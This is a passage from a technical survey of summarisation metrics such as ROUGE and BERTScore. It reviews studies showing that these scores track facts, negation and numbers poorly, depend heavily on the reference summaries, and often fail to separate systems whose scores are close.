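| Verb with subject, object or both | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The shares in a column may not add up to 100%, because the categories overlap and some matches fall into none of them. For example, "the" in "the trampoline" counts as a stopword and also counts towards the topic, because it is part of a noun phrase.

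The 2.2% almost certainly underestimates how much information is shared. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that their proxy misses facts stated without a verb, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". It also misses synonyms. "Reese ran" and "Reese sprinted" report nearly the same event, but ROUGE does not match the verbs, so the pair does not count. A matching number counts as a topic word, even though it may be the most important fact in the sentence. Deutsch and Roth believe that adding more grammatical patterns would not change the result much, but they did not test this.

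The experts' content units avoid most of these problems, so 25% is a better estimate. This is more than ten times the grammatical figure but still a minority of the score.

Both estimates also depend on the summaries. If a candidate were identical to its reference, nearly all its matches would fall within shared facts. The TAC systems date from 2008 and may have missed many of the facts in the references, so the share for current LLMs could be well above 25%. The grammatical share was three times as high on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but the articles and references also differed.

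#### Why topic matches separate capable models poorly

Scoring summaries by topic can rank systems well when some of them miss the topic. On TAC 2008, Deutsch and Roth computed a version of ROUGE that counted only words in noun phrases, so it ignored what happened to the people and things in a summary. Across 58 systems, its system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE.

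This becomes less useful once every system gets the topic right. The 2020 version of the paper by Deutsch and Roth compares the two neural systems, computing ROUGE-1 F1 separately for different kinds of words:

| Words counted | 2017 system | 2019 system | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 39.2 | 41.9 | 2.7 | 6.9% |
| Stopwords | 42.0 | 44.1 | 2.1 | 5.0% |
| Noun phrases | 39.0 | 41.6 | 2.6 | 6.7% |
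| Numerals | 22.0 | 26.6 | 4.6 | 20.9% |
| Verb with subject and object | 5.8 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 22.4% |

The newer system improved most on numerals, by 4.6 points. But numerals supplied only 2.5% of ROUGE's matched weight on these articles, so this improvement hardly affected the overall score. Verbs with both subject and object improved just as much in relative terms, but by fewer points because both systems scored so low on them. This compares only two systems, both old, but it shows how an overall score can understate an improvement in the facts.

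### Wrong numbers and negations

Researchers can test a metric's response to errors directly by making one controlled change to a text and recording how far the score moves. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, did this with 35 kinds of change to English translations from ten languages, most of them with about 1,000 examples. To compare metrics with different scales, they divided each drop in score by the drop that an empty text would cause:

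$$z = \frac{s(r,t) - s(r,t')}{s(r,t) - s(r,\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the metric, $r$ the reference, $t$ the original translation and $t'$ the altered one. $z$ is 0 if the change had no effect on the score and 1 if it lowered the score as much as deleting the whole text would.

For BERTScore, a wrong number had an average $z$ of 0.044 and a wrong gender, such as "she" for "he", 0.067. Lower-casing the whole sentence had a $z$ of 0.33, more than seven times the value for the wrong number. RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from small letters, so lower-casing may leave several tokens without an exact match. Yet the wrong number is the more serious error, since it would deceive readers who would have no trouble understanding the lower-case sentence.

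#### Numbers in financial text

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness by changing numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. In one example, BERTScore gives "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%" a similarity of 97.6 points. The pair with 3.56% and 4% gets only 96.4, although its numbers are much closer. The tokeniser splits "3.56" into three tokens, so the sentences with the closer numbers differ in more tokens.

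BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a number, however. Huang and colleagues made several altered versions of each sentence and checked whether the version with the number closest to the original scored higher than the one with the number farthest from it. It did in 92% of cases when they changed the numbers at random, and in 83% when they used rules such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. FinBERT, an encoder with extra training on financial text, did about equally well.

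The results were much worse when they compared altered numbers across different sentences. With rule-based changes, BERTScore gave the higher score to the pair with the smaller numerical change in only 48% of cases, about the same as guessing. They call this near-complete failure, but the test is arguably too strict. One altered number weighs less in a long sentence than in a short one, so the comparison partly measures sentence length. Still, researchers also average BERTScore over texts of different lengths when they rank models.

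#### Negation

*LexFlip* (2026) tested edits that reverse the meaning of French legal sentences, such as deleting a negation, swapping "before" and "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. With the French encoder CamemBERTv2, BERTScore averaged 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.982 for reversed ones and 0.193 for unrelated statutes. Reversing the law therefore used up only

$$\frac{1.000 - 0.982}{1.000 - 0.193} \approx 2.2\%$$

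of the distance between an identical and an unrelated text. Rescaling would not change this percentage. The seven metrics based on embeddings, including BERTScore variants, ranged from 2.2% to 3.9%. A simple measure of word overlap reached 7.9%. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 67%.

For translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) planted errors in the references and left the candidates unchanged. The results are still informative about errors in candidates, because BERTScore F1 treats the two texts symmetrically. Adding or removing a negation lowered the raw score by 1.1 points on average. Replacing the reference with a neighbouring sentence from the same document lowered it by 6.6 points, and typos across 30% of the text lowered it by 6.8. If one model made a negation error with that average effect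 in 10% more of its outputs than another, its system score would be only 0.11 points lower.

Sensitivity to negation also varies between languages. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that negation lowered BERTScore markedly in Tamil and Telugu but less in the other languages studied.

#### Whether the encoder or the metric is to blame

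A common explanation is that language models such as BERT do not understand negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several studies that support this. In one, BERT filled in missing words in sentences and gave the same answers whether or not the sentence contained "not".

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that many tests exaggerate how poorly embeddings detect reversed meaning, because a negation usually adds one word and keeps the rest, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. In its test texts, word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.72 for reversed statements and about 0.06 for full paraphrases. The reversal changed the sentence's embedding less than the paraphrase did in all 180 comparisons. When overlap was held equal, the reversal changed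 it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Those experiments used one vector for each whole text, not BERTScore's token matching, but they suggest that encoders register negation to some extent. This helps little when comparing two models, because real outputs do not overlap equally with the reference. One model may paraphrase correctly while another keeps the reference's wording but gets a fact wrong. The 180 unequal comparisons are closer to that situation than the 36 equal ones.

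Training can make a metric more sensitive to negation. Anschütz and colleagues retrained BLEURT, a neural metric that learns from human ratings, on thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. On the DEMETR data, the $z$ for a negation rose from 0.15 with the standard version, BLEURT-20, to 0.93 with the retrained one. The retraining did little for wrong numbers, where $z$ rose only from 0.05 to 0.09.

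### Where BERTScore improves on ROUGE

BERTScore detects errors much more reliably than ROUGE. Karpinska and colleagues also counted how often each metric scored the original translation above the altered one. BERTScore did so in 98% of cases and ROUGE-2 in 67%. For minor errors, such as misspellings, the figures were 98.5% and 47%. The study counted ties as failures, and ROUGE-2 often gives both versions the same score, for example when the altered word already had no match.

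These results are compatible with the low sensitivity to numbers. The two translations in each DEMETR pair differ by only one error, so even a tiny drop in the score ranks them correctly. Summaries by two models differ in dozens of ways, and the effects of those other differences on the score can easily outweigh such a small drop.

BERTScore also handles synonyms better than ROUGE. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) tested metrics on 60 pairs of user stories, short descriptions of what software should do. ROUGE averaged 55 points for paraphrases and 50 for stories with different meanings, a gap of 5 points. BERTScore with a small BERT encoder averaged 85 and 60, a gap of 25.

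The same study concluded that larger encoders discriminate poorly, based on the 81 points RoBERTa-large gave to stories with different meanings. However, unrelated sentences average about 83 points with the usual RoBERTa-large settings, so 81 is low for that encoder. A raw score alone does not show how well an encoder separates paraphrases from other texts.

The evidence on word order is more mixed. Shuffling the words of a text leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, as *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) confirmed on machine-written summaries of financial reports. BERTScore can detect the change because each token's embedding depends on the tokens around it. In DEMETR, it scored the original sentence above the shuffled one every time. But in the financial study its accuracy was only 60%, and ROUGE-2 did best. Length may explain the difference,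 since a longer text contains more tokens that could closely match a displaced word.

Better handling of synonyms matters more than better handling of word order when comparing capable models, because these models rarely scramble their words. Recognising synonyms makes the comparison fairer to a model that paraphrases freely. It can also bring system scores closer together, because it removes some of the score differences caused by wording and adds little sensitivity to facts.

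### Whether the metrics reward fluent writing

If the scores depend so little on facts, they might instead reward fluent writing, and the original SummEval study seems to offer some support for this. In that study, people rated summaries by 17 systems, all older than today's LLMs, for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. ROUGE-1 agreed more with the fluency ratings than with the relevance ratings, although relevance is closer to what ROUGE was meant to measure. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.52 for fluency and 0.41 for relevance.

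Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, note that ROUGE-1 "appears to perform well as a fluency metric", but argue that this is mostly a coincidence. The systems that wrote more relevant summaries also tended to write more fluent ones, so a metric that tracks relevance will also correlate with fluency. To check, they divided the 1,700 summaries into five groups, each containing summaries with similar relevance ratings, and recalculated the correlations within each group. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and fluency shrank by about 90%. When they held fluency constant instead, ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance changed by only 9%.

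Holding relevance constant reduced BERTScore F1's correlation with fluency by 43%. BERTScore may therefore somewhat reflect fluency itself, but the correlation was already weak, at 0.24 across systems.

Ernst and colleagues also damaged the summaries by replacing every verb with its dictionary form, which produced phrases such as "have restart his row". They then ranked the systems with METEOR, the metric that had agreed best with the fluency ratings. No damaged system fell below systems that had originally scored significantly lower, although human raters preferred the undamaged summaries from those lower-ranked systems every time. This test is weaker than it looks, because METEOR counts words with the same stem as matches and so ignores many changes of verb form. Without stemming, ROUGE-1 would lose a match wherever a verb that had matched the reference was changed.

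They ran a similar test for factual consistency with ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words. After they replaced the people named in a system's summaries with other people from the same article, only two of the 17 systems fell in the ranking.

Grammatical errors usually lower the scores. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written news summaries in various ways and compared them with ten other human summaries of the same article. Most metrics gave lower scores as the researchers removed more articles or prepositions or changed more verb forms. The simplest explanation is that the damage removed words that had matched the fluent references. A fluent sentence about something else would still score low, so the metrics reward fluency only when it brings the wording closer to the reference's.

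When He and colleagues cut off the ends of the summaries, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 did not consistently fall, even though the summaries lost information. BERTScore recall fell but precision rose, and the two changes cancelled out in F1. The researchers suspect that different summaries of an article overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so the remaining text matched the references better on average. They recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight.

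## How the reference text limits the score

Two competent people who summarise the same article usually pick somewhat different facts and phrase them differently, so even an excellent summary only partly matches its reference. In the studies below, human summaries score between 27 and 47 on ROUGE-1 against other human summaries. Capable models already come close to the human scores, and improving on the reference does not raise a model's score.

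### How human summaries score

*The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* (Schluter, 2017) used 30 sets of news articles from DUC 2004, each with four human summaries of about 100 words. This task is different from the headline-length one described earlier. Human summaries averaged 39.9 points on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2 when each was scored against the other three in its set.

For *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014), four researchers each summarised work on question answering in 250 words. When the summaries were scored against one another, they averaged 16.3 points on ROUGE-2, but one got 7.6 while the other three got 18 to 20. The low score shows that its writer made different choices from the others, but that doesn't make the summary worse.

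*SQuALITY* (2022) is a dataset of questions about science-fiction stories. Four different writers answered each question. The best model tested on it was BART, an older language model, which received the story sentences most relevant to the question. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected mostly one-sentence summaries that researchers had written of biology and medicine papers. Some papers had several summaries, so Lyu and Ke could score the researchers against one another. Of the five open models they tested, Gemma 3 came closest to the researchers on ROUGE and BERTScore.

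| Test set | Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Human writers | 46.6 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 86.2 |
| Story questions | BART | 41.5 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 85.5 |
| Research papers | Researchers | 27.3 | 6.8 | 21.6 | 88.2 |
| Research papers | Gemma 3 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 88.2 |

BART's answers were much worse than the table suggests. Human raters gave them 28 out of 100 for overall quality and gave the human answers 91. This gap of 63 points in the ratings corresponds to 5 points of ROUGE-1 and 0.7 of BERTScore. (The human answers had three references to match and BART's had four, which slightly favours BART.)

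Gemma 3 scores even closer to the researchers, 1.0 points below them on ROUGE-1 and 0.07 below on BERTScore. Lyu and Ke did not collect quality ratings, so Gemma's summaries could be almost as good as the researchers' or much worse, as BART's were. The comparison is also rough because the researchers' scores come only from papers with more than one summary.

Human-written answers get BERTScores not far above those of unrelated texts. On SQuALITY, human writers score 86.2, while the usual baseline for random sentence pairs is about 83.1. On a scale where that baseline is 0 and an exact copy of the reference is 100, the human score would be only about 18.

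### Why a better summary may not score higher

Suppose a reference and a candidate have 50 words each and share 20 of them, for a ROUGE-1 of 40. The candidate's author then adds a ten-word sentence about an important fact that the reference omits. If none of the new words match, F1 becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 20}{60 + 50} \approx 0.364$$

The summary is more informative but scores 3.6 points lower. A summary that corrects an error in the reference also loses points, because the corrected word no longer matches.

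Using several references does not remove the ceiling if the metric averages over them. If two 50-word references share 20 words, a 50-word candidate can match at most 20 words in both references and 30 in only one, so its average score cannot exceed 70 out of 100. Schluter points out that a score of 100 would require all the references to contain exactly the same *n*-grams. Many programs use the best score instead of the average, in which case a candidate can reach 100 only if it has the same *n*-grams as one of the references.

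Text can also score above the human level without being better. Schluter had a program pick sentences from the source articles to maximise ROUGE-1 against the human summaries. Its extracts scored 50.5, over ten points more than the human writers. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with a limit of 805 words, the same method scored 83.6. The highest attainable score varies greatly between datasets, so a ROUGE-1 of 45 may be close to the maximum on one dataset and far below it on another.

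### The model that readers preferred and ROUGE ranked last

GPT-3 was an early example of a model that readers liked better than its scores suggested. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared it with BRIO, then the leading system trained specifically for news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including summarisation. Three readers judged each article, choosing the best and worst of three summaries based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The table counts majority choices. The metric scores also include PEGASUS, another system trained on news summaries.

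| System | Readers' best | Readers' worst | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 24.7 | 85.8 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 31.4 | 86.4 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 28.5 | 85.9 |
| PEGASUS | – | – | 34.9 | 28.2 | 85.8 |

These results are for CNN articles. The percentages for "best" add up to more than 100 because readers could pick more than one summary. The four systems' BERTScores were within 0.6 points of one another. ROUGE separated the systems more but ranked GPT-3 last, 6.6 points behind BRIO on ROUGE-1. Until then, researchers had considered gaps of five or more ROUGE points fairly trustworthy.

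The likely reason is that BRIO, PEGASUS and T0 had learned from the dataset's reference summaries, while GPT-3, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, had not. BRIO's summaries copied more from the article and contained more names, dates and percentages, as the references do. Results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, support this explanation, since it was the only one of the four missing from T0's training data and the only one on which GPT-3 outscored T0.

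The readers' choices and the metric scores were based on different summaries, however. Readers saw summaries of 100 CNN articles from 2022, which GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training. The metrics needed references, so Goyal and colleagues ran them on summaries of 500 articles from the older test set. They noticed no difference in GPT-3's quality on the older articles but did not ask readers to check. Readers preferred GPT-3 overall, but it was the unanimous choice for fewer than 30% of the articles, and BRIO got at least one of the three votes for more than 60%.

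### Models that write differently and models that write alike

The gap was wider still on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence references. BRIO scored 41.0 on ROUGE-L and GPT-3 scored 20.6, and BRIO led by 3.2 points even on BERTScore. Yet readers preferred GPT-3's summaries for 57% of recent BBC articles and BRIO's for 20%. Similarity metrics can therefore separate models by a wide margin when only one has learned the references' style, but this margin is weak evidence of quality.

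General-purpose LLMs differ less in style than people do. *References Matter* (2025), the study by Casola and colleagues described earlier, compared the wording, grammar and meaning of summaries of the same document. Summaries by the four LLMs varied far less than summaries by different people, especially in grammar and meaning.

Newer models have similar writing habits. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The models generally used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than the human writers, and followed the order of the source more closely. Liu and colleagues did not compute ROUGE, but models that choose similar words will tend to match a reference about equally well, even if one makes more mistakes.

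Whether strong models write better summaries than the reference depends on the test set. In the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, raters ranked the human reference above a given model 66% to 90% of the time. They found the references more informative and more faithful to the source, though less coherent than the summaries by GPT and Claude. On GUMSum, Casola and colleagues' raters gave Claude 3.5 higher marks than the human writers for coherence, fluency and relevance, and equal marks for consistency. GUMSum asks for a single sentence, while Liu and colleagues included very long documents and summaries of several sources, where models may have more trouble finding what matters. ROUGE cannot tell whether a summary is better or worse than the reference, because it lowers the score for differences in either case.

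### Poor references in news datasets

Many reference summaries were not meant to be summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset, on which SummEval is based, uses the bullet points published with each article. XSum uses the article's introductory sentence and removes it from the text that models summarise.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate these references alongside summaries by ten LLMs and two systems trained on news summaries. The raters judged 37% of the XSum references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Most models also scored higher than the references on coherence and relevance.

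Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used automatic measures and found similar faults. About 11% of the names, numbers and dates in the CNN/Daily Mail references did not appear in the article, compared with under 2% of those in BART's summaries. On XSum the figures were about 49% and 40%. Some of these details are probably true, because the sentence removed from an XSum article to serve as the reference often introduces the people and places. But a model cannot get them from the remaining text, and one that invents such details may match the reference by luck.

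When the references are poor, a metric can favour less accurate models. On XSum, the Kendall's tau with faithfulness ratings across models was −0.27 for ROUGE-L and −0.23 for BERTScore. Both metrics correlated much better with coherence, at about 0.7, and the XSum references are fairly coherent. When Instruct Davinci's prompt included five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. This suggests that a negative correlation can arise because models that imitate the references pick up their wording, which raises ROUGE, but also add unsupported details as the references do.

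Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, with three writers per article. The table gives ratings averaged over both datasets.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

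Using the freelancers' summaries as references changed the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum from negative to clearly positive. This first test covered only 50 articles, one metric and one aspect of summary quality, but it suggests that ROUGE's failures are partly due to the references.

Better references do not solve the problem of models that match or exceed them. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the freelancers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's about equally often, even though the model copied much longer passages from the articles. There is no obvious reason why a later model that improved on both would score higher on ROUGE.

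### How rankings change with the reference

Most test sets have one reference per item, so the ranking a paper reports depends partly on who wrote the reference. Casola and colleagues measured this effect on their three datasets, which have several references per item: 11 for each of SummEval's 100 articles, five for each of GUMSum's 48 documents, and usually four for each of the 489 articles in the DUC2004 headline task.

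They first scored each human summary of a document against the other human summaries of it. On SummEval, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for each article's human summaries were about 35 points apart on average. The spread across models' summaries was under 20 points, and much smaller for LLMs alone. The comparison is imperfect because the human and model summaries were scored against different sets of references, but it suggests that the choice of human writer can affect a score more than the choice of LLM.

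*Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task* (2022) found similar instability when models had to summarise what several accounts of an event have in common. The researchers scored the same outputs against four references. For each pair of references, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ROUGE scores for three models and kept the highest value. These correlations still averaged only 0.33 to 0.38.

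Differences on single documents could still cancel out over a whole test set. To check, Casola and colleagues drew one reference at random for each document and ranked the models by their system scores. They repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, a tau of $\tau$ means that two rankings order a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the model pairs the same way. The table gives the averages, including those for METEOR, which also matches synonyms, and the trained metric BLEURT.

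| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | SummEval, 4 LLMs | GUMSum, 4 LLMs | DUC2004, 4 LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, two ROUGE-1 rankings of the 20 systems agreed on about three quarters of the pairs. BERTScore rankings agreed on about 90%, but 16 of those systems date from before LLMs, and some pairs were probably easy to order. On GUMSum, where the BERTScores of all four LLMs were within a quarter of a point of each other, the BERTScore rankings agreed on only 58% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

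The DUC2004 rankings hardly changed, at least for ROUGE. Casola and colleagues suspect that this is because the summaries are very short. The dataset also has ten times as many documents as GUMSum, so random variation averages out better, and the models' ROUGE scores are further apart.

BERTScore was the least stable metric on DUC2004, probably because of near-ties. With all references, Claude and GPT-4o were 0.12 points apart, Qwen and Llama were 0.09 apart, and the two pairs were separated by more than a point. If the choice of reference decided the order within each close pair at random and never affected the other four comparisons, two rankings would agree on five of the six comparisons on average. That would give a tau of 0.67, close to the observed 0.71.

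BLEURT was the most stable metric overall, but a stable ranking can still be wrong, so Casola and colleagues also compared the metrics with human ratings of individual summaries. The correlations were weak for the older systems on SummEval and even weaker for the four LLMs on GUMSum, where there was sometimes no correlation.

### What more references can repair

More references make rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE with the best match among five to ten references was about as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging ROUGE over the references worked better than keeping the best match. However, part of the stability gained by adding references comes from the sampling method, because two random draws of four references from the same five share at least three, and rankings that use all five are always identical.

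It is less certain that adding references improves agreement with human ratings. When Casola and colleagues added references, the correlations rose for the older systems on SummEval. For the LLMs on GUMSum, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlations. The number of references also had little effect on the correlations on SQuALITY. Taking the best score across four references instead of the average raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 37.9 to 41.5, but an increase that is similar for most candidates does not help to rank them.

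A cheaper option is to reword the reference a test set already has. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, such as by changing the sentence structure or formality, and kept the candidate's best score across the versions. In one example, the reference says that "the banana is her most loved" fruit and a correct candidate says "hers beloved is banana". Adding three rewordings raised the candidate's BERTScore from 92.3 to 95.8. The method improved agreement with human ratings in tests on translation, summarisation and image captions.

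Studies of BLEU, the word-matching metric used for translation, found less benefit from adding references. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found only slight gains, even from paraphrases that people had written to be as varied as possible. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that using several references together did not improve correlation with human judgement over using one, but replacing the standard reference with a paraphrased version did. The quality and style of references may therefore matter more than their number.

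In summarisation, rewording the reference helps candidates that state its facts in other words, but not those that choose different facts, because all ten versions omit whatever the original omitted. Adding a different choice of facts requires a new summary written from the source. An LLM could write one, but Casola and colleagues warn that LLM-written references may introduce biases, since LLMs vary less in their writing than people do. A model could then score higher just because its style resembles that of the LLM that wrote the references.

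## Whether small score differences agree with human judgement

Researchers usually defend a metric by showing that it ranks systems much as people do. ROUGE and BERTScore often pass this test when the systems differ widely in quality. They do much worse on systems with close scores, which are the ones papers usually compare.

### How a mix of good and bad systems flatters a metric

Researchers usually measure agreement with the system-level correlation. For each system $i$, they average the metric's scores over all items to get $\bar{x}_i$ and average the human ratings to get $\bar{z}_i$. They then correlate the two lists of averages. Some use Pearson's *r*, which measures how close the points $(\bar{x}_i, \bar{z}_i)$ lie to a straight line. Others use Kendall's tau, which depends only on how each list ranks the systems.

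Tau counts easy pairs and hard pairs equally. Suppose a study includes five weak systems and five strong ones, and the metric scores every strong system above every weak one but orders the systems within each group at random. Of the 45 pairs, it gets all 25 pairs between the groups right, and on average 10 of the 20 pairs within them. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so here it averages (35 − 10)/45, or about 0.56, even though the metric is no better than chance at choosing between two strong systems.

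One or two very bad systems can be enough to produce a high Pearson's *r*. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) correlated metrics with human ratings of systems from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation's annual competition, with and without outliers (systems whose ratings were far from the median). The table gives results for BLEU, which counts shared words, and YiSi-1, which compares contextual embeddings much as BERTScore does.

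| Translation | Systems | Without outliers | BLEU, all | BLEU, without outliers | YiSi-1, all | YiSi-1, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| English–German | 22 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 13 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

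For English–Kazakh, removing two systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgement from 0.85 to 0.58. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its correlation for English–German fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so two of the 22 systems accounted for all of the correlation.

Removing outliers sometimes makes a metric look better. Most metrics scored the Gujarati–English outlier too high, so their correlations with human judgement rose without it. Mathur and colleagues warn that reporting only the correlation without outliers would hide a real error in such cases.

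They also compared 1,362 pairs of systems. Most translation papers reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but gains of this size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when the BLEU gap was 3 to 5 points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. The five metrics also tended to make the same errors. The other four shared more than half of any one metric's wrong decisions, so a gain on several metrics is weaker evidence than it seems.

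### Pairs of systems with close scores

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, ran a similar check on summaries, starting with the size of the gains in published papers. In 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that proposed a new system and tested it on CNN/Daily Mail, the best two systems differed by an average of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points. The gaps ranged from 0.12 to 1.28, and twelve of the 23 were under half a point.

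Deutsch and colleagues then recalculated tau using only pairs of systems whose scores were about that close. The human ratings came from SummEval, which has relevance ratings for 16 systems, and REALSumm (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*), which covers 25. Each collection has 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Deutsch and colleagues averaged the metric scores over the whole test set of 11,490 articles, as researchers do in practice.

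| Metric and collection | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Which pairs count as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | Within 0.5 points |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 | Within 0.5 points |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | Closest fifth, within about 0.2 points |

ROUGE-1 therefore predicted the human ranking about as well as a coin toss when the gap between two systems was as large as a typical paper reported. About 24 of the 120 pairs of SummEval systems were within half a ROUGE-1 point. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of those pairs as the human judges did and 11 the opposite way.

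BERTScore did better on its own closest 24 pairs, ordering about 17 of them as the raters did (tau = 0.42). A gap of 0.2 BERTScore points can therefore be somewhat informative, even though it looks smaller than one of 0.5 ROUGE points. However, these systems date from 2017 to 2019 and differed more in quality than most LLMs do today.

Any imperfect metric would show some of this drop, because an error reverses a small gap more easily than a large one. The low correlation matters more than the drop. Both metrics correlated nearly perfectly with human judgement for pairs with large gaps, and Deutsch and colleagues conclude that many small gains over the years probably added up to better systems, even if a good share of the individual gains were not real. Large gaps can also mislead when the systems write in different styles. For example, readers preferred GPT-3 to a system that scored 6.6 ROUGE-1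 points higher.

#### How certain these correlations are

Deutsch and colleagues call their figures the best estimates available but caution against firm conclusions, because there are few close pairs and there may be too few human ratings to tell which of two similar systems is better.

If a coin toss decided the order of each of the 24 close pairs, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.20. The observed tau of 0.08 is therefore compatible with no agreement, but also with a modest correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. The true uncertainty is larger because the same systems appear in several pairs.

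The human ranking is uncertain as well. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two random samples of 100 articles and ranked the systems by human ratings on each, the two rankings had a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the difference between two systems' ratings has a standard deviation of one point across articles. With 100 articles, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.2 points. If the true difference is 0.1 points, the human ratings could easily rank the two systems in the wrong order, and a perfect metric would then appear to disagree with people. Deutsch and colleagues recommend having raters compare similar systems directly, instead of spreading the ratings over many systems of very different quality.

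Even the correlations over all pairs are imprecise. In an earlier paper, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (2021), Deutsch, Dror and Roth repeatedly drew random samples of both systems and articles and recalculated tau on each. On SummEval, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 orders between 9% and 54% of system pairs differently from people. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true figure is near either end. They also cite a 2013 estimate that ROUGE misordered about 37% of pairs among the best systems in the TAC evaluation campaigns of 2008 to 2011.

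#### Why REALSumm gives higher correlations

ROUGE-1's tau over all pairs was much higher on REALSumm than on SummEval, partly because of how the human scores were collected. REALSumm split each reference summary into content units, about ten on average, such as "Bayern Munich beat Porto". Crowd workers then marked which units each candidate summary contained. A candidate got no credit for other important facts from the article, just as it gets none from ROUGE. The scores therefore measure overlap with the reference, using human readers instead of word matching, and are weak evidence of whether the reference chose the right facts. The SummEval relevance ratings do not have this limitation.

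The choice of articles may also matter. Bhandari and colleagues picked REALSumm's articles from across the range of metric scores, while SummEval picked its articles at random. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this made the REALSumm summaries easier to rank, but the correlation on close pairs was still zero.

### Whether high scores or close scores cause the disagreement

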